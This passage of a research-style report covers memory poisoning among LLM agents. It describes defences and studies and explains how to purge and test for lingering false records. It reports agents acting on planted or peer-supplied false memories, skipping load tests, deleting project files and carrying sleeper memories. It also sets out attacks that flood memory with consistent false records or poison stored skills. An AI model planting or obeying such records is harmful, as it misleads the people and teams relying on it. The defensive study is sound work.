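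According to the interview's introduction, MemoryTrap showed that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that carry out part of a task). Habler himself says, more cautiously, that an infected memory "might" spread to another user's chat or to a subagent. The interview gives no success rate and describes no real attackers using the method. It is good evidence that outside content could reach lasting memory in a widely used product, but not that this harmed anyone.

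Security practitioners often describe the danger in similar terms. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the company Conscia, who warns that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later. The sleeper experiments suggest that this is possible.

### A polluted web and a shared message board

A false recommendation can also last without entering any assistant's memory. In March 2026, Chinese AI assistants recommended a wristband that did not exist, after false material about it had appeared on the web. An assistant that searches the web for each question can repeat such a mistake in every new session, even if its memory is cleared, so the case isn't evidence that the assistants remembered anything. Similarly, in the network experiment by Yu and colleagues, the shared web alone led most agents to accept invented claims.

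A message board can work in the same way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board in July. These totals don't show whether the messages' influence outlasted a session. Agents that run at the same time can affect one another through their current contexts, and that effect may end when they stop. The board carried influence across sessions only if an agent with a cleared context read older messages and acted on them. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the time of each message with the start of the session in which an agent read it, then check what that agent did next.

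## Keeping peer content out of lasting memory

An owner can limit what other agents leave in an agent's memory without waiting for such an investigation. The table lists eight measures in the order they apply to a record.

| Measure | Link it breaks | Useful learning it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read peer content in a separate session | Reading, for the main session | The agent cannot relate what it reads to the user's current work | The separate session writes to the same memory |
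| Decide what the agent may write | Writing | Good advice of an excluded kind | Bad advice looks ordinary |
| Attach provenance | Action, or retrieval if a program filters by label | Little, unless the program drops everything from peers | The label names only the last writer, or the model ignores it |
| Keep instructions apart from facts | Action | Procedures that peers have worked out | A false fact can work like an instruction |
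| Ask a person to confirm consequential records | Writing | Records that nobody gets round to approving | People approve out of habit |
| Set an expiry date | Retrieval | Facts that are still true | Copies restart the clock |
| Limit who writes to and reads from a shared store | Writing and retrieval | The experience of agents outside the group | An agent with permission can be wrong |
| Check records again at retrieval | Retrieval | Unusual but correct records | Most of the stored records share the same mistake |

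### Before anything is written

OpenClaw and Hermes both let users schedule background reading in a separate session. If the user later asks the coding agent to save what it learned today, the forum thread won't be in its context. This protection disappears if the separate session can edit MEMORY.md, and it weakens if that session sends a free-form summary back to the main conversation. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much separation helps. Repeating the HEARTBEAT experiment with separate sessions would provide one.

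*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a strict write rule. A saved workspace holds task settings, tool configuration, generated code and version history, but no conversations, reasoning or tool-call logs. This rule would exclude the reviewer's message about driver X. But if the coding agent had already built a service with driver X, the saved code would still use it.

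A write rule can also make memory more useful. *MemGuard* (2026) has a verifier judge each finished task and stores the verdict with the record. Agents using it did better than agents using ReasoningBank, a system that distils lessons from past tasks, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points on terminal and software tasks and 5.3 to 7.9 points on one of the web benchmarks. Only part of the gain came from filtering records at the time of writing, and the rest came from using the verdicts later to rank, merge and retire them. The verifier was judging finished tasks, and a peer's advice is harder to judge.

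Some rules for writing to memory keep out corrections. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service they had built. MemClaw rejects near-duplicates immediately and looks for contradictions only afterwards, so it can reject "the service runs in region B" as a near-duplicate of "the service runs in region A". Of 400 attempted writes, MemClaw rejected 206. In all 90 cases where it admitted both conflicting records, it replaced the older one. The test texts were repetitive, so the rejection rate for real corrections may be lower. Still, a duplicate filter may keep the first claim about driver X and refuse the correction.

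### Labels, instructions and facts

Margalit and colleagues also stored 50 chains of four records, with each record linked to the one it came from, and recovered every chain with the right writers. However, the test program supplied those links, so the test doesn't measure how well an agent that condenses ten messages into one note can determine which of them the note depends on.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses that problem by signing each record cryptographically and estimating which retrieved records influenced each new one, so that distrust of a peer's post extends to notes derived from it. Of the three configurations tested, only MemLineage reduced the success of all three attacks to zero. The tests ran in a deterministic harness built to isolate the mechanism. They are good evidence that the rule works when the links between records are right, but they don't show how often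 a live model would miss a link.

A label protects an agent only if something acts on it. Kwon found that naming the user as the source barely changed the decisions of four of five models, so having a program enforce the label is safer. For example, the program could refuse to release a service if the only justification is a record that traces back to a peer.

Keeping instructions apart from facts means that peer content can enter memory as a report but never as a standing instruction. Wilson and colleagues did this in part by denying their agents write access to SOUL.md. The separation would stop a peer from adding "defer to other agents' reviews" to the persona file, but it would not stop every harmful record. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026; not the *AgentPoison* group) gives the example of a stored note that routine cleanup means clearing the entire workspace. The note reads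 like a fact, but an agent that relies on it deletes project files when asked to remove only temporary ones.

### Confirmation and expiry

The users in the HEARTBEAT experiments in a sense approved the false records by asking the agent to save what it had learned, but they had never seen the thread. A useful confirmation request shows the record's exact wording, its source and what it would change. In MINJA, the attacker provided the approving feedback, so the person who approves a record should not be the one who supplied it. Asking about five records a day that concern releases, passwords or payments may be practical, but if the agent asks about all forty it would save, its user will probably stop reading them.

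Agents may not remove old records on their own. *Agentsensus* (2026) gave agents in simulated stories the tools to forget and revise memories. Across four memory back ends and two models, the agents never used these tools, though they constantly saved and recalled memories. A program therefore has to remove old records.

Whether deleting old records removes harmful ones depends partly on which date is used to judge their age. Lin and colleagues point out that keeping the most recently used records may preserve harmful ones and discard legitimate ones. Similarly, if notes expire after 30 days but the coding agent writes a new one whenever it chooses driver X, the advice never expires. A copy should therefore inherit the date of the original.

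In the earlier model of stored influence, raising the loss per session from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers the long-run level from 10 to about 3, with self-copying at 0.08 and new influence at 0.2. But the expiry rule that raises the loss also removes advice that is still correct. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) proposes tracking whether a record still agrees with the team's current decisions, which would let old but valid records stay. Neither approach helps if the agent acts on a harmful record the day after saving it.

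### Who may write to and read from a shared store

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li et al., 2025) combines private and shared memory. Each record stores when it was created, which user and agents contributed to it, and which sources they consulted. An agent can read a record only if the user it is serving currently has access to all the contributing agents and the agent itself has access to all the sources. An agent that loses access to a source therefore also loses access to the records derived from it.

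They tested this with five simulated users who asked six specialist agents questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory reduced database calls by up to 61% compared with keeping memories isolated. Accuracy averaged above 90% and was only slightly lower without sharing, so the main benefit was less repeated work. The test included no planted false records. The rule checks permissions but not whether records are true, so a reviewer with access could still store bad advice about driver X. Limiting how many agents can read that advice would at least lower its reproduction number.

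Access rules can also fail in the software. Margalit and colleagues had 24 agents in four groups search for secrets that belonged to a particular group or agent. MemClaw returned the secret in 72 of the 164 searches that it should have refused (44%), and failed to find it in 4 of the 28 permitted searches. These searches used a key valid for the whole customer account and named the group only as a filter. Another test in the same study found no leaks in 80 attempts, so 44% is not a general leak rate.

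The researchers also found that an agent with a restricted key could fetch another group's record if it knew the record's identifier. The service fixed this the next day, and 36 further attempts all failed. *AIM* (2026) instead builds the access rule into the search index, so one user's private records cannot appear in another user's search results.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) adds that each record should reach only the users and agents who are permitted to see it and for whom it is valid. This condition matters for influence as well as privacy. For example, advice to use driver X may be right for one team's database and wrong for another's.

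### Checks at retrieval

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks memory records against one another just before the agent uses them. It retrieves several records, has the model reason from each one separately, and drops any record that leads to reasoning too different from the rest. It stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson, which the agent consults before acting.

The paper reports that its defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches the retrieval stage of its health-record test, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Measured from start to finish, attacks still succeeded in 6 to 36% of runs with the defence, depending on the model and search method, and in every run without it. Planted records that rarely got through retrieval seem unlikely to explain a 36% success rate, so the final measure may also count ordinary errors. On tasks without an attack,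 accuracy changed by between −11.7 and +14.1 percentage points, and it fell in half of the eight comparisons.

The method assumes that most of the retrieved records are sound. In one test, retrieving eight records instead of four lowered attack success from 36% to 4%. The version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check when there is only one record, because there is nothing to compare it with. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that adds so many consistent false records that they become the consensus. Honest peers could have the same effect. If five reviewers have praised driver X and one load test contradicts them, the check may discard the load test.

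ExpGuard assesses each record using its text, its origin and the current task. Like DriftGuard, it learns from replays with and without a record's harmful content. If it predicts that a record would help an attack or make the task fail, a language model rewrites the record and ExpGuard checks it again. It withholds records that still look risky after a set number of rewrites.

The ExpGuard paper compares several defences on three agent benchmarks. One defence is Agent Memory Guard from OWASP, a software security foundation. According to Vectorize's *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning*, a vendor's guide that recommends it as a baseline, it screens every read and write for signs such as embedded commands, leaked secrets and unusual size. The table gives percentages averaged over the benchmarks. The middle columns show attack success for three kinds of planted content, and the last shows how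 often the agents completed their legitimate tasks while under attack.

| Defence | Direct override | False records of success | Sleeper memories | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 58.1 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| PIGuard | 21.1 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 44.2 |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | 20.3 | 42.0 | 46.9 | 45.5 |
| A-MemGuard | 22.2 | 15.5 | 22.2 | 59.6 |
| Language model that audits and rewrites | 19.0 | 27.2 | 34.1 | 57.0 |
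| ExpGuard | 13.1 | 12.7 | 19.5 | 65.6 |

PIGuard and the OWASP tool work reasonably well against direct overrides but much less well against content that resembles ordinary experience. Dash and colleagues found the same for filters on MPBench. Content from honest peers would usually resemble ordinary experience too. ExpGuard did best, but Chen and colleagues both built it and ran the comparison. The last column also doesn't show how much a check hinders an agent that nobody is attacking.

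### What a filter does to 1,000 records

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents propose 1,000 records for a shared store, including 20 harmful records. A filter blocks 90% of the harmful records and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Admitted | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 stopped records, or 27%, are harmful. Useful records are so much more common that even with a small error rate, the filter wrongly stops more of them than there are harmful records to catch. If only 2 of the 1,000 records were harmful, the same filter would stop about 50 useful records, and harmful ones would make up less than 4% of those stopped.

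ExpGuard's measured rates give a similar result. In one of its tests, 6.6% of the records were risky, and it caught 70.8% of them while flagging 10% of the rest. In 1,000 such records, it would catch 47 risky ones, miss 19 and flag 93 harmless ones.

A filter therefore shouldn't delete the records it blocks. *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* stores contested content separately. Someone who reviewed the 67 blocked records could recover the 49 useful ones.

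The two harmful records that got through make up only 0.2% of the store, but the number of times agents act on them depends on how many agents read them. Suppose each agent retrieves both records once a month and acts on a retrieved record 20% of the time. That leads to 0.4 harmful actions a month if the records are in one agent's private memory, and 20 if they are in a store that 50 agents read, not counting the effects of any new records those agents write as a result. The harmful records that got through are also likely to be the ones that look most like good advice, so a second filter that checks for the same signs may miss them too.

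### How much agents should share

People who would restrict memory sharply can point to two findings. Xiong and colleagues found that their agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether agents use shared memory well, respect access rules and honour requests to delete information. Across 91 long episodes, it found a consistent tension between these goals.

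Others hold that agents get much of their usefulness from shared experience. Gao and Zhang (2024) argue in *INMS* that working in isolation limits what agents can do in open-ended work. Ding and colleagues add that stored experience lets an agent avoid repeating work and adapt without retraining. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that current multi-agent systems tend to share either all memory, which leaks private information, or none, which prevents agents from learning from one another.

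The strongest figures for sharing come from Rezazadeh and colleagues, who saved work by letting agents reuse answers drawn from known sources. This supports sharing findings that a reader can check, such as a load test result with a link to the log. It is much weaker support for an open store that also holds a reviewer's opinion of driver X or a rule for skipping tests. Those could stay private, with an expiry date, until results support them. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that deciding who may read a record does not settle which records should shape a group's behaviour at all.

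How much peer content to keep out of memory depends on the deployment. To find out, the owner should run copies of the agents on the same work with no peer records, with checked findings only, and with open sharing. For each version, the owner should measure the share of ordinary tasks completed, the time or money spent per task, and the number of harmful actions, both in normal work and after planting some bad records. The owner should also count the useful records that each rule blocks and measure how long a correction takes to reach every reader. The owner should repeat these tests after changing the model because, according to *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, no earlier defence guarantees a limit on false alarms that still holds after such a change.

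Sharing is worthwhile if

benefit per task > extra harmful actions per task × cost of one harmful action

Suppose sharing memory saves two minutes per task, and one bad release takes 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to repair. Sharing then saves time overall only if it causes fewer than one extra bad release in 1,200 tasks. A trial of 100 tasks without a bad release is too small to show whether the rate is that low. The owner would need about 3,600 tasks in a row without a bad release to put the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate at 1 in 1,200. If that is too many to run, the owner can share memory for ordinary work and require a person's confirmation before each release.

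## Removing stored influence and checking that it stays gone

Some bad advice will get past these measures or arrive before the owner adopts them. Suppose the reviewer falsely tells the coding agent on Monday that driver X has passed its load tests, and the agent writes this in its daily note. By Friday, three more records are based on the claim: a weekly summary in MEMORY.md that praises driver X among other news, a rule that services using driver X need no load test, and a note in the shared database that approves driver X for new services. All three can still have an effect if Monday's note is deleted.

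| What the owner does | What still carries the claim | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes Monday's note | Summary, rule and shared note | Only that note |
| Deletes the note and everything derived from it | Nothing, if the program recorded every link | The other news in the summary, unless a program rebuilds it |
| Restores Sunday's copy of the private memory | Shared note | Everything the agent saved since Sunday |
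| Wipes the private memory | Shared note | Everything the agent ever saved |
| Adds a correction | All four records | Nothing, but the correction has to reach the context whenever the claim does |

### Deleting a record and its descendants

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what survives the first option. The researchers gave an agent an invented secret code, had a program copy the message into a summary, and deleted the message. A second agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked once for the code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it in about two thirds of cases after the message was deleted, and never when it hadn't received the code.

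In a further test, memory held only the three parts of the code, in separate records, and the rule for joining them was public. Three models still reconstructed the complete code in 62 to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the program also removed every summary based on the deleted message and rebuilt the summaries from the remaining messages.

That zero depends on the summaries being word-for-word copies and the program having a complete list of their sources. An agent that turns advice into a rule in its own words may leave no such list.

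Rules of this kind seem to matter more than the originals. In Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, an agent wrote new skills after each of five rounds of terminal tasks, with its earlier skills in the context. Success peaked at 62.3% in the third round and fell to 50.0% by the fifth. Deleting eight harmful skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost, and deleting their descendants as well recovered 6.7. One faulty skill, for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git, had shaped two later skills. When the researchers deleted only the faulty skill, the two later ones remained and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks. With only 50 tasks, each success rate has a confidence interval about 30 points wide, so the sizes of these recoveries are very uncertain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a similar result for SkillJack, an attack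 through stored skills, in which 80.0% of the skill-based attacks still worked after the original poisoned records were deleted.

Deleting all descendants can also destroy a lot of good memory, though much less is lost when each summary covers only a few turns. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that counts every source visible to the writer of a record as a source of that record. When the writer summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

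*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective repair. It traces what depended on a faulty record, keeps anything that also has an independent trusted source, and redoes the steps that affect the final answer. For example, if the coding agent had run its own successful load test, its summary could stay.

In 150 test cases, this selective method corrected the failed answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases with the selective method and 12.1% with the language model. These rates match 34 of the 128 cases corrected by the selective method and 14 of the 116 corrected by the language model. If so, the repair lasted in 94 cases with the selective method and 102 with the language model, which puts the language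 model ahead.

One possible reason is that the selective method deactivates a derived record only if it repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier. A general rule to skip load tests could stay active because it repeats no such detail.

### Restoring an earlier copy

Shang and colleagues call the damage from faulty skills irreversible, but they tested only deletion. Their agent's weights never changed, so restoring the 105 skills from the third round should have returned its success rate to about that round's level, because the model would have received the same input. The agent would, however, have lost any good skills from the last two rounds.

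Restoring an earlier copy of the memory avoids having to trace every record derived from another agent's note, but the owner has to know when the exposure happened. If the note was saved on Monday, a copy from Tuesday would bring it back. Restoring an old copy can also bring back records that somebody deleted later for other reasons, such as a customer's private data. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to reflect all later deletions and changes in access.

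### Restoring the persona but keeping the memory

An owner may also restore only the most visible file. If a peer has persuaded the agent to rewrite SOUL.md, the owner might put the old version back but leave the memory unchanged. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini. The original self-description asked for careful answers that admit uncertainty, and the edited one asked for decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was in place, the agent received requests for speed and confidence and could store them. A second model then scored the agent's answers to five tasks, from 1 to 7, on how strongly they showed the edited style.

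| Self-description | Memory | Score for the edited style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Accumulated | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Accumulated | 5.4 |

After the restoration, the score was still 3.4 points above the original level, or 68% of the 5-point change. This is reasonable evidence that restoring one file isn't enough when the memory encourages the same behavior as the edit. It doesn't show that the edit itself had a lasting effect. In the stored requests, the user said that speed mattered more than completeness, so the agent may have been following the user's wishes. An agent that had kept the original self-description and received the same requests might also have scored 5.4, but Tallam didn't test such an agent.

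A second experiment, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, measured how far the answers moved from those of an agent with the original self-description and no memory. The table gives this distance in meaning, calculated with an embedding model.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited, with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

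On a second measure, which counts changed characters, memory added little to the effect of the edit (0.774 rose to 0.829 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.732 to 0.754 for Haiku). Any change to the context might also move the answers this far, so Tallam does not claim that memory caused the result. The memory was also a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks. It would have been the same without the edit, so it could not have carried the edit forward.

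Tallam plans a larger study that also restores the self-description and clears the memory. The model then receives exactly the same input as the control agent, so the design guarantees that it will return to normal, apart from random variation. The planned runs with neutral filler text of the same length will be more informative.

### Hysteresis in a group

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. For example, a heater that switches on below 18 degrees and off above 21 may be on or off at 20, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling.

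In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) looked for this in groups of 30 agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-3B, using claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. At each step, an agent that didn't believe the claim learned how many of its peers did and could adopt it, while a believer could keep or abandon it. Some agents, called "zealots", never abandoned it. The researchers raised the share of zealots from zero to 40% and then lowered it again.

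The belief needed substantial pressure from zealots to take over the group, but every agent kept it even after the last zealot was removed. The area between the paths for adding and removing zealots was 0.067 for a plausible 22°C, 0.096 for 35°C and 0.252 for an implausible 45°C. If these areas cover the whole tested range, the average gaps in the share of believers are about 17, 24 and 63 percentage points. The paper concludes that an established belief is "harder to dislodge than it was to prevent".

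That could be because something in the agent holds on to the belief, or because its neighbours keep supplying it. The simulation contains both possible causes. The prompt for a believer begins "You currently believe this claim", which works like a one-line memory record. It then states how many of ten peers still accept the claim, which is all ten in a convinced group.

Peer influence alone could produce the same pattern. For example, agents with no memory might accept a claim whenever at least six of their ten peers do. Five zealots among those ten would convince nobody. But once everyone believes the claim, each agent sees ten believers, so the belief survives without any zealots. To measure how much an agent's own memory contributes, the researchers would have to keep its "you currently believe" line and remove all information about its peers. They did not do this, so the result doesn't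 show that a single agent's memory resists correction.

The result may also be partly due to the instructions, which told the agents that they tend to accept what enough trusted peers accept. The researchers withdrew the pressure, but nobody argued against the claim. In Yu and colleagues' network, a platform notice calling a claim false did reduce acceptance considerably.

In a repeat with Mistral-7B, an agent without the belief became more likely than not to adopt the plausible claim once about two of its ten peers accepted it. For the implausible claim, it took nearly all ten. If an owner clears one agent's memory and returns it to a group that still believes the claim, the agent may therefore soon believe it again.

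### Testing before and after cleaning

A single test right after cleaning would miss this, so the owner should test copies of the agent once before cleaning and at three points afterwards, alongside a copy that never received the advice.

1. Before cleaning, confirm that the test tasks detect the influence. Otherwise, finding none afterwards means little.

2. Clean the memory, start a new session and test immediately. Use ordinary tasks as well as direct questions about driver X, and keep the full replies. In Saleh and colleagues' experiments, some replies contained the secret in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise, so they counted as failures to recover it.

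3. Let the agent work without its peers or the shared stores until every background process has run, including summaries, index updates and backups. Then test again.

4. Reconnect the agent to the same peers and stores, without warning them or correcting their records. Test after one session and again after several. Do the same with the copy that never received the advice.

At each point, testers should record separately whether the agent repeats the claim, whether it writes the claim back to memory, and whether the claim returns in another fresh session. A filter that blocks new copies doesn't remove the old record, and the agent can still repeat that record without writing anything new.

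| Right after cleaning | After the delay | After reconnecting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Influence | Influence | The cleaning missed a record |
| None | Influence | Influence | A background process or backup brought the claim back |
| None | None | Influence | Peers or shared stores supplied it again, or their messages led the agent to retrieve a surviving record |
| None | None | None | The influence is gone, as far as these tasks can detect |

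### A surviving record or a new exposure

The third row has two possible explanations, which call for different repairs. Comparing the cleaned agent with the never-exposed copy helps to tell them apart. Suppose that after reconnecting, the cleaned agent skips the load test in 30% of tasks and the never-exposed copy skips it in 28%. Nearly all of the influence is then new, so cleaning the agent's memory more thoroughly would achieve very little. If the cleaned agent instead skips the test in 45% of tasks, some of the old influence has probably survived, provided there are enough runs to rule out chance.

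A record's date is not a reliable way to tell whether influence found after a cleaning is new or left over, because the agent may have recently rewritten an old record. What was in the agent's context when it wrote the record is better evidence. If the context included a peer's message sent after the cleaning, the influence probably came from a new exposure. If it included an older private record, the influence probably survived the cleaning.

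The tester can also mark the new exposure by changing a detail in it. If the reviewer originally claimed that driver X handled 5,000 requests per second, the tester changes this to 6,000 in the copied peers and shared stores before reconnecting them. An agent that then cites 5,000 is probably using an old private record. The marker doesn't help if the agent leaves out the number.

If the claim comes from a shared store, the owner should remove it there before cleaning the agents. Otherwise, the coding agent may read the shared note the next day and write the same rule again.

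### When a wipe is a complete cure

For an agent with fixed weights, a wipe removes all of an exposure's influence if three conditions hold:

- The weights are the same as before the exposure. Nobody has trained the model on the agent's transcripts or added a trained component.
- The wipe covers everything that the program carries into later sessions, including transcripts, search indexes, skills, instruction files, scheduled jobs and backups that could restore them.
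- The exposure no longer affects the tasks the agent receives or what its tools return.

Under the two-line model, if the conditions hold, the cleaned agent behaves like one that was never exposed, apart from random variation. The tests therefore only check whether the conditions hold.

The second condition is easy to miss because not all memory is text. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which stores what it learns in a table of numbers while its learned parameters stay fixed. They also cite evidence that a model's decisions can change when a program reuses its saved calculations instead of reprocessing the same visible text, because those calculations retain information from the earlier context. A wipe has to clear these stores too, even though nobody can find the claim by reading them.

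Wiping the coding agent's private memory would fail the third condition, because the shared note would still list driver X as approved and the billing service would still run on that driver. Changing the memory also can't reverse a payment or an email that the agent has already sent. Wang and colleagues exclude such irreversible effects from the scope of their repair.

Even a complete wipe doesn't protect the agent if it encounters the reviewer's claim again. The wipe also deletes any correction, so the agent would treat the claim as new. Unless the owner wants the agent to start from nothing, it is safer to remove the false records and keep a short, sourced note that driver X has not passed a load test.
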